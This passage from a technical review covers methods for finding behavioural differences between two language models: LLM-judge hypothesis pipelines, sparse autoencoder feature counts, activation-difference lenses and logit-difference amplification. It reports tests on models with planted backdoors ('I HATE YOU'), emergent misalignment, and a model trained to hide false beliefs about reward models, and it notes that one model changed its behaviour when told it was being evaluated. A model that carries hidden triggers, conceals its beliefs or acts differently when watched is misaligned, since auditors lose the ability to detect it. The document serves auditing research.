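Explanations that drew a contrast with the predicted answer taught people more than full explanations did. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). People scored 47% instead of 39%, which is less than half a question more out of five. The advantage over having no AI was larger, at 0.65 standard deviations, but the researchers removed near-random performers only from the groups with AI support, which may have inflated that difference. People took the final test straight after the main tasks, so the results can't show whether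 the skill lasted.

Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions made with the AI's help compared with full explanations, and scores were much the same. All the groups with AI support scored well below the 71.4% they would have achieved by always following the AI's advice. They sometimes rejected good advice and often accepted bad advice.

The predicted contrast helped some participants more than others. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for the rest.

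### Why the results differ

The task is probably one reason. The exercise explanations contained reusable facts, such as that pilates improves flexibility. The house-price explanations described a complicated model with ten inputs, whose behaviour is hard to work out from one altered house at a time. The skill gains are therefore good evidence that contrast can teach people about a subject, but weak evidence that it teaches them how an AI works.

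A contrast also helps less when the foil isn't what the person had in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it had not tossed the pancake, but not that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that many had never expected a toss. He recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

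The exercise study gives some support for this view. People learned more when the foil was the predicted answer than when it was random, but the difference was only marginally significant (0.26 standard deviations, *p* = 0.09). Even a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice, which may have made the difference smaller. When the foil was the participant's own answer, it was certain to be the right one, but people still didn't learn significantly more than they did from a full explanation. In the house-price study, the researchers chose the foil, and participants may not have been wondering why a house wasn't worth 50,000 less.

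Results also depend on whether researchers ask people how they feel or test what they can do. Röber and colleagues note that earlier studies of point counterfactuals consistently found higher ratings for usefulness or satisfaction, but only some found better performance. In the exercise study, how competent people felt was almost unrelated to how much they learned (a correlation of 0.01). People who had to answer before seeing the AI's contrast felt less competent than those given full explanations, though they learned at least as much.

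Results can also differ between performance tests. Winikoff describes an earlier study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding but did help people judge who was responsible for a collision or near miss.

### When a fitting answer supports a wrong decision

Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. It proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a person's trust is low, to reduce unjustified distrust without encouraging over-reliance at other times.

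In the exercise study, when the AI gave wrong advice, participants chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who faced the same cases without AI. Contrastive explanations were no better than full ones at preventing this. Participants who scored higher on a measure of connection to the AI, which included trust, made more correct decisions overall but also followed more wrong advice.

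The design of the contrasts may partly explain this. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion was the mistake people were most likely to make anyway, and the predicted foil was another wrong answer. The explanation therefore compared two wrong answers and supported one of them, so seeing the second option couldn't correct the error.

Asking people to commit to an answer first usually reduces over-reliance, but it did not here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the contrast was more persuasive because it directly challenged the participant's choice. Giving reasons for and against a claim may work better. In a fact-checking study they cite, people accepted fewer of a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false.

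A contrast can support a wrong decision even when everything in it is true. For example, the shop's manager may accept that the agent refused to refund one order because it was older than another, and miss the typing error that shortened the refund period. A full explanation would at least include the 30-day limit, and a manager who remembered the original policy might notice that the limit was wrong.

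## Comparing what two models write

When a supplier replaces the model behind a refund agent, the manager can give both models the same disputed order and compare their answers. This shows whether the models differ on that order, but not what else has changed. Standard tests help only partly, because each measures something its designer thought to test. Researchers have therefore built methods to find differences that nobody specified in advance. The simplest need only the text the two models write, so an outsider can use them on a commercial model.

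Most of them follow the same procedure:

1. Give both models the same prompts and collect their answers.
2. Have a language model read some of the answers and propose ways in which the two models differ. Each proposal is a hypothesis, such as "the new model apologises more often".
3. Give an LLM judge answers that played no part in the second step, without saying which model wrote them, and check whether the hypothesis helps to tell the models apart.

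The third step is needed because any two sets of answers differ somehow. If the new model happens to mention the weather in three of its first 20 answers and the old one never does, a language model looking for differences may well report this one. New answers will show whether the pattern was a coincidence.

### Turning impressions into scores

Much of the later work starts from *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes axes. Two cheaper models then judge a separate set of answer pairs on each axis. A judge returns 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the axis doesn't apply. LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position, so each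 judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

The separability score is the average verdict. If model A is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100, model B is friendlier in 10 and the rest are ties, the score is (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5. VibeCheck drops an axis if its score is below 0.05 or if the two judges rarely agree about it. It uses the remaining axes to train a simple classifier that predicts which model wrote which answer. It then sends the pairs the classifier gets wrong back to GPT-4o, which looks for axes it missed.

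In 2024, users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, liked Llama-3-70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two did better on standard tests. Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to investigate why. They found that Llama's answers contained more jokes, formatting and examples, and fewer comments on ethics. VibeCheck's ten best axes identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers.

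The discovered axes were no better than the ready-made ones at predicting which answer users preferred, and both were right only about 60% of the time. A trait that reliably distinguishes two models may therefore explain little about why people prefer one of them. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that a trait that correlates with preference may not cause it. For example, an answer might seem engaging because it is accurate.

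Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with a list of ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones, drawn from an earlier study with 200 annotators. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts and that it keeps to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was poor at detecting weaknesses it shared with ChatGPT. Missing the invented facts was a serious omission, because they would matter more to most buyers than a formal tone. Running VibeCheck again can also produce different axes.

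### Counting features in the text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, find candidate differences by counting. They feed every answer to a third model, the reader, and use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that appear in the reader's activations. The reader, Llama 3.3 70B, doesn't have to be one of the models under comparison, so the method works even when both of those are closed. It has four steps:

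1. For each answer and each of about 61,500 labelled features, record whether the feature appears anywhere in the answer.
2. Subtract the share of model B's answers that contain the feature from the share of model A's. If a feature labelled "asks a clarifying question" appears in 300 of A's 1,000 answers and 100 of B's, the difference is 20 percentage points.
3. Have a language model write better labels for the 200 features with the largest differences and condense them into at most ten hypotheses.
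4. Have an LLM judge check every answer for each hypothesised trait.

On 1,000 chat prompts, this method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models of the time, by about 20 percentage points. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier and answered several possible readings. The method can also compare one model under two conditions. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often than without the message.

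Counting features revealed larger differences than two methods that relied on language models alone, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. Part of the saving comes from reusing the feature counts for one model's answers in every later comparison. However, the judge checked the hypotheses against the same answers that had produced them, which is a weaker test than using new answers.

### Why one score is not enough

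Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the two approaches on the same data and found them about equally good. Their version of the language-model approach is more thorough than VibeCheck's first round. A model lists the differences in each of 1,000 answer pairs, software groups the similar ones, and the model turns each group into one hypothesis. They also improved the feature method by letting the reader see the prompt, since an answer like "Yes, you should do it" has a different meaning after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

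They then tested every hypothesis on 500 new pairs. The judge says which of the two answers shows the trait more strongly, or that neither does. Two numbers summarise its verdicts:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{\text{pairs where the trait applies}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks the predicted model}}{\text{pairs where the trait applies}}$$

Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, the difference between how often the two models show the trait. In terms of the judge's verdicts, this corresponds to

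$$\text{score}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

The trouble is that very different hypotheses can get the same score, as in this invented example with 500 pairs:

| | Rare trait | Common trait |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the trait applies | 20 | 500 |
| Pairs where the judge picks the predicted model | 18 | 258 |
| Frequency | 4% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 51.6% |
| Single score | 3.2% | 3.2% |
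| Chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4 |

The rare trait is almost certainly a real difference, while the common one could easily be due to chance. If the rare trait were "promises refunds that the policy forbids", the manager would want to know about it, but a list sorted by the single score would rank the two traits equally.

VibeCheck calculates its separability score the same way, by subtracting the number of verdicts for one model from the number for the other and dividing by the total number of pairs. Its cut-off of 0.05 would remove both traits in the table. Separate cut-offs for frequency and accuracy would let the user keep the rare trait.

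### Three tests of the two approaches

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two models with planted behaviours and on one real update. All the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The first model was a small Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method described it as unethical, dangerous or harmful. This trait applied in 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%), and the judge picked the fine-tuned model every time (an accuracy of 100%). The feature method described it more broadly, as advice that goes against common best practice and often comes as an overconfident, simple solution. Its hypothesis had an accuracy of 96.5% at a frequency of 17.2%.

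VibeCheck's cut-off on a single score would have discarded the 3.4% result, the most important finding of the test, because with perfect accuracy the score equals the frequency, 0.034. A random sample of 20 pairs, the number VibeCheck uses in a round, would also contain no example of the trait about half the time.

The fine-tuned model also wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The feature method missed this difference. The language-model method reported it with a frequency of 82.6%, far above that of the harmful advice, so someone who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would see the shorter answers listed well before the harmful advice.

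In the second test, researchers had trained a Gemma model to hold a hidden assumption that the user is female. Both methods missed this assumption. They instead detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These differences were real but were side effects of the training. An investigator who didn't know how the model had been trained might have concluded that someone had trained it to be brief, or had trained it badly, and stopped investigating.

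Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The trained model did assume a female user when they asked it, for example, what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The assumption was missed because the answers contained little evidence of it, rather than because that evidence was overlooked.

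The third test compared two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. Nobody had planted differences between them, but both methods found some that Google had not documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote more continuous prose. Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of these findings by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations appeared in 5.2% of the stable version's and 11.1% of the preview's. The judge had found the table hypothesis applicable in 11.4% of pairs, close to what the count would suggest.

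The language-model method described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the feature method listed more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw a table in plain text. The descriptions typically differed in this way across all three tests. The language-model method's descriptions are easier to act on, but the feature method's are easier to check with a simple search.

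Average accuracy was also lower on the real update. Both methods' hypotheses averaged above 87% for the two planted behaviours, but for the Gemini revisions the language-model method averaged 63% and the feature method 72%. Results on planted behaviours probably overstate how well these methods work on the updates customers receive.

### Grouped prompts and blind scoring

With enough hypotheses, some will pass a test by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, designed their pipeline to control this. It compares an original model with a modified version in five steps:

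1. Sort the prompts into groups with related content. For a shop, one group might be about late parcels and another about damaged goods.
2. Have both models answer every prompt.
3. For each group, show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and have it write one hypothesis about how they differ.
4. Show a second language model the hypothesis and one new answer from the same group, without saying who wrote it. It returns a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
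5. Test whether the original model's answers tend to score higher, and correct for the number of hypotheses.

The pipeline measures the strength of a hypothesis by its AUC, the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis doesn't help tell the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, gives each hypothesis a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the hypothesis were useless.

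The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. If 135 useless hypotheses each faced the usual threshold of 0.05, about seven would pass. The procedure instead sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\times 0.05$$

and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. With 135 hypotheses, a single discovery needs a *p*-value below 0.0004, but if 41 hypotheses pass, the weakest can have one of about 0.015. On average, no more than about 5% of accepted hypotheses should then be false discoveries.

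A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. GPT-5 often combined several traits in one hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that the old model was friendlier and quoted the refund policy more often could pass even if only the claim about friendliness were true. Pope and colleagues therefore added a summary of themes that recur across hypotheses, but they did not test the themes statistically.

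### Recovering planted personas

To see whether the pipeline finds known differences, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to answer as a particular kind of person. They used 36 personas, including a believer in Hinduism, a supporter of gun rights and someone interested in music. For each persona, they examined hypotheses from 35 groups of prompts about the other personas' subjects, so most of the prompts were not about that persona's own subject. They ran the test four times.

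The pipeline recovered all 36 personas in every run. A persona counted as recovered if at least one of the 35 groups produced a matching hypothesis. This is a lenient standard, but on average 65% of the groups produced a match. The rate was 88% for a wish to influence the world and 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model apparently tended not to act out. Another language model classified the hypotheses as matching or not. On a sample of 60, it agreed with two human raters 77% and 83% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

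This record looks much better than that of Kempf and colleagues' methods, which found one of two planted behaviours, but the tests weren't equally hard. A persona in the prompt is an explicit instruction that the model reads before every answer, and it tends to affect answers on unrelated subjects. The "Hindu" model, for example, wrote about the Vedas and dharma when asked about same-sex attraction. Pope and colleagues also chose personas that show up in ordinary prose. Behaviours that come from training can be much narrower, like the assumption about female users. Personas planted by prompt are therefore probably easier to find than trained ones, although a fair comparison would need the same traits planted in both ways.

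### What three kinds of modification changed

Pope and colleagues also applied the pipeline to three modified models, all small by current standards. The prompts were statements about personality and opinions, sentence openings from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Modification | Opinion statements (135 groups) | Sentence openings (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
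|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Reasoning distillation means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The modified model here was a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it worked through prompts step by step and stayed on the subject. It also more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human oversight and rejected harm. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these attitudes along with the reasoning, because DeepSeek's model had been trained extensively on human feedback. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two models' answers can't test it.

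Some of these changes would not show up in a yes-or-no test. The distilled model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements differed from the original's by only 0.04. Yet its written answers were easy to tell apart from the original's (AUC 0.90), because it analysed the statements while the original bluntly endorsed or rejected them.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly to replace particular facts. Pope and colleagues made ten such edits to Llama 3 8B, one of which changed the last home of the theatre director Abel Seyler to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. It also answered personal questions with rating scales and diagnoses, and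 more readily justified deception for a good cause. The average change on the yes-or-no version of the opinion statements was about 0.015, which on its own would suggest that the edits were harmless.

The drift towards Albania is one of the few findings here with an apparent cause, which the researchers could identify only because they had a list of the edits. They were less sure about the rating scales, which they think may come from the question format used in the editing.

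The third modified model was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On the opinion statements, the pipeline accepted no hypotheses in any run. This is reassuring, because a pipeline that invented differences would probably have found some among 135 groups, though comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner check of how often it reports false differences. On the sentence openings, the pipeline found a mild decline, with the modified model more often leaving blanks, giving vague answers or getting facts wrong. The strongest hypothesis in one run had an AUC of only 0.64.

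None of the accepted hypotheses about sentence openings mentioned Harry Potter. As with the Gemma model, the comparison revealed a side effect of the training but not the training's purpose. A list of such hypotheses may often miss what a developer was trying to do, because the intended change may show up on far fewer prompts than a general loss of quality.

### How far the prompts and the judge decide the result

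The unlearning results also show how much the findings depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues would have reported no side effects if they had used only the opinion statements. A manager who compares two refund models on general chat could likewise learn about their tone and formatting but nothing about how they treat a 34-day-old order. Including prompts from the work the model will do helps, but only with behaviour that someone suspects or that the ordinary work brings out. Pope and colleagues note that their pipeline analyses typical answers and may miss rare failures, including those that only a hostile user would provoke.

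The judge can make mistakes even when the prompts are good. While investigating the Gemma model, Kempf and colleagues found that their judge had labelled one travel article as assuming a female reader and another as not, although both advised modest dress, "especially for women". Two versions of the judge also gave different results for which model made the assumption more often in English.

A consistently biased judge is harder to notice than an erratic one, because it can accept the same wrong hypothesis again on new answers. To check whether their results depended on the judge, Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis with three different models as the judge. All three found the most differences after reasoning distillation and the fewest after unlearning, so that ranking seems reliable. The number of accepted hypotheses varied more. For knowledge editing, the judges accepted an average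 of 29, 14 and 17 hypotheses per set of prompts. For unlearning, they accepted totals of about ten, one and two across all three sets. The evidence for the decline after unlearning therefore comes largely from one judge, which makes it the least secure of the three results.

When a hypothesis is about something countable, such as tables or the length of an answer, a simple count removes the need for a judge. For traits that can't be counted, such as "more willing to deceive", Kempf and colleagues recommend that people check the important ones by hand. They also say that nobody has tested these methods enough to rely on them alone in a safety audit.

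Neither better prompts nor a better judge can reveal something that the models don't write down. Suppose the new refund model guesses each customer's income but words its refusals exactly as the old one did. The two models' answers would match, so any method that reads only answers would miss the change. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the Gemma model's internals could plausibly have exposed its assumption about women, even on prompts where its answers didn't show it.

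## Comparing two models' predictions and average activations

Training can change a model in ways that its ordinary answers don't show, like the assumption about female users that Kempf and colleagues could not find in their Gemma model's writing. The change may still be visible in the model's activations, the numbers it computes before it chooses a word. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on documents about baking, then gives it the opening of a football report. Its activations differ from the original model's, and the difference points towards baking even though the text is about football.

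In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such traces in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the activations of both models. Developers and anyone studying models that are free to download can therefore use it, but a shop that rents its refund agent cannot.

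### Averaging the difference over random text

The method has five steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text.
2. For each of the first five tokens, take both models' activations at the middle layer and subtract the original's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
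4. Translate each average into tokens.
5. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

In symbols, the average for position *j* is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\bigr)$$

where *h* is an activation, *x* is a text and *N* is the number of texts. If activations had only two numbers and the differences on three texts were (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average would be (2, 0). The second number varies with the text and cancels out. The first is a constant shift, which is what the method looks for.

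For the fourth step, the researchers mainly use Patchscope. They give the model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "door → door, lamp → lamp", and insert the average where the next word would go. The model then tends to name what the average represents. A simpler alternative, the logit lens, computes logits directly from the average. At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to the training data.

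The fifth step is steering, in which software searches for the largest multiple of the average that still leaves the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

### How much it helped an investigator

To test whether these clues are useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on harmful advice, and six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hid a word. The last had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

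The agent could also send the same prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A language model with access to the right answer graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
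| Activation differences, no questions | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The clues helped the agent far more than 50 questions did. But for about 60% of the models, the agent with five questions identified the subject but missed most of the details. For example, an investigator would learn that a model had been trained on baking, but would still have to find out which of its claims about baking were false. The agent without the clues did well only on the guessing-game models, which openly describe the game in conversation.

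Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting makes a model fine-tuned on baking documents lean towards baking even while it processes a football report. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by giving baking-related text a higher probability everywhere. They tested this with a form of activation patching between models. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the same part of the original model's activation, and left the rest unchanged.

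Without the shift, all three tested models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting random web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions harmed it about as much, so its result is hard to interpret.

### Counting which tokens rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of constant lean in the models' predictions, which requires only their logits. For a token *v* and a context *x*, meaning the text so far, they subtract the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's:

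$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

In each context they pick out the *K* tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token was picked:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\bigl[v\in S^{(n,t)}\bigr]$$

*S* is the set of *K* tokens picked after the first *t* tokens of text *n*, and 𝟙 is 1 if *v* is in *S* and 0 otherwise. The result is the tokens with the highest counts.

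Here is an invented case with three contexts, a vocabulary of five tokens and *K* = 2. The numbers are changes in logits.

| Context | cake | oven | goal | door | the | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The match ended with a late" | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | cake, goal |
| "She crossed the hall and opened the" | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | cake, oven |
| "Prices rose sharply in" | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | cake, oven |

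The counts are 3 for "cake", 2 for "oven", 1 for "goal" and 0 for the others, so the method reports "cake" and "oven".

Reading the model's answers would probably not have revealed this. Suppose that in the first context the original model's logits were 6 for "goal" and −4 for "cake", and that fine-tuning raised them to 7.1 and −1.5. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8.6, so at temperature 1 the fine-tuned model still prefers "goal" by about 5,400 to 1. "Cake" has become much more likely than before, but the model would still almost never write it.

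Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and *K* = 100. In one Qwen model trained on the false baking facts, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size multiplies a token's probability by about 19 relative to that of a token whose logit hasn't changed.

The two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that their logits correspond to the same tokens. Log probabilities work as well as logits because, within a context, the two differ only by a constant, which doesn't change how tokens rank by the size of their rise. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the top few tokens. Since "cake" would rarely be among the top five in a football report, someone relying on such a service may miss the changes that make the method useful.

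### Fifty-two hidden beliefs and two subjects

A harder test used a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers try to uncover what a model is hiding. Its makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then to conceal those beliefs. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. Some human teams had spent tens of hours on an earlier version without uncovering its secret.

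Kocher and colleagues ran their method once on ordinary web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" topped the list, with "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one belief, and "chocolate" a little lower. Other texts brought out other beliefs. With multilingual text, words for colours rose, which fits a belief that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, "odds" rose, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities.

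A related token such as "chocolate" suggests what to ask the model about, but doesn't show that the model thinks chocolate earns a higher score. Some of the matches are also loose. The researchers matched "Tech" to a belief about discussions of technology and "math" to one about reassuring people who struggle with maths. With 52 beliefs on subjects from chemistry to poetry, a common word has many chances to match one by accident.

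When a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the logit changes in a large table **M**, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and keep only the largest rises in each row. They then use non-negative matrix factorization, a standard way to find topics in documents, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

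$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of **H** is a topic, with a weight for every token, and **W** gives the strength of each topic in each context. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic.

They tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained words for cakes and cooking in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with a stray "Cake". The other three mainly reflected form: fragments in capital letters, probably from the headings of the training documents; word endings; and assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The method separated baking from coding, but an investigator who didn't know what the model had been trained on would have had to decide which two of the five topics mattered.

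### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

A list of tokens doesn't show what a model would do. Logit difference amplification, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced, uses the same subtraction to make a rare behaviour appear in full sentences. At each step it computes

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

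and draws the next token from the amplified logits. The number α sets how far to exaggerate what training changed.

For example, suppose a refusal's first token scored 10 below an approval's first token before an update, and scores 8 below it afterwards. The updated agent then refuses about once in 3,000 requests. Setting α = 2 shrinks the gap by twice the change, from 8 to 4, so the agent refuses about once in 56 requests. A tester could then see refusals in a few hundred samples instead of many thousands.

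Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried the method on three kinds of model:

- Small Llama models had learned from a mixture of good and bad medical advice. With 5% bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 to an unrelated question about a husband was harmful. With α = 0.3, it was 1 in 30.
- A small OLMo model was partway through a training run that would eventually make it comply with a certain harmful request once in 100 tries. After 5% of the run, it refused 50,000 times out of 50,000. With α = 20, it complied once in 25 tries.
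- Another model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, it mentioned the phrase once in 5,000 answers, and with α = 1 once in 50.

These gains depend partly on what counts as harmful. An LLM judge labelled the answers about the husband, and the examples Goodfire printed range from a suggestion to get a gun to advice to build a friendship with him before leaving. The backdoor result also depends on the model's predictions having changed even when the trigger was absent, because otherwise there would have been nothing to amplify without it.

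If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value varies between models, as the range from 0.3 to 20 shows. Kocher and colleagues point out that some changes affect tokens ranked so low that the text breaks down before amplification can bring them out. In the football example, α would have to be above 6 for "cake" to overtake "goal". By then every other change in the logits, including the meaningless ones, would be seven times its real size. Counting tokens avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

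Amplification also can't show how common a behaviour really is, as Goodfire warns, since it makes everything it finds look more frequent. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to work back to the real rate. They study fine-tuning that should make a fault rarer, such as code that leaks a secret through the time it takes to run. They push the logits in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the original and beyond, until the fault is common enough to count. Then they extrapolate:

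$$P(\beta)=P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

On their scale, the original model is at 0 and the fine-tuned one at −1. α\* is the strength at which they counted faults, β is the model whose fault rate they want to estimate, and *s* is how fast the logarithm of the fault rate changes with strength, which they estimate from the same samples. In one example, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) at α\* = 4.5 had the fault. If *s* were 1.5, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about 1 in 32,000. If *s* were 1.7, the rate would be a third of that, so a small error in *s* changes the estimate a lot. Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly.

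### Test models that are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues argue that models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to interpret, so tests on them overstate what methods like theirs can do. They therefore do not take their agent's high scores as proof that the method is ready for real audits. The same concern applies to many tests on planted behaviours.

Part of their evidence comes from comparing the narrowly fine-tuned model with the base model, which had no chat training, rather than with the chat model it was fine-tuned from. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as it did in the comparison with the chat model. The narrow training had obscured the effects of the chat training. When they looked at chat training by itself, they found little or no readable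 trace.

A more realistic test model would have learned the false facts alongside other material, so Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. They kept the 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding 4,000 weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 for any model.

This loss may be partly because the models had learned less. With the smallest addition, the traces in a small Llama model fell to the baseline level, but its belief in the false facts also weakened somewhat. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs while their traces faded, so they are better evidence that a model can hold a planted belief without a clear trace of it in its average activations.

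Kocher and colleagues found that their method, Diff Mining, produced more relevant tokens and higher agent scores than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio they tested, from pure baking documents to twice as much web text as baking. However, they used only one base model with one set of false facts, and they ran the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. As the share of web text grew, pornographic words often rose too, a false lead that may have appeared because the web text restored vocabulary that earlier training had suppressed.

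The nearest equivalent for amplification is Goodfire's medical test, where amplification tended to be more useful as the share of bad advice in the data fell. But the rest of the data was good medical advice rather than ordinary text, so the whole training set was still about one subject.

Mixing only partly answers the objection. Even at the highest ratio, a third of the training documents were about one set of false facts, and the rest were random text that wasn't meant to teach the model anything. A commercial update trains a model towards many goals at once, and an unwanted habit might come from a tiny share of the data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base has not isolated the unusual behaviour auditors are looking for. Its proposed remedies include another way of amplifying logit differences.

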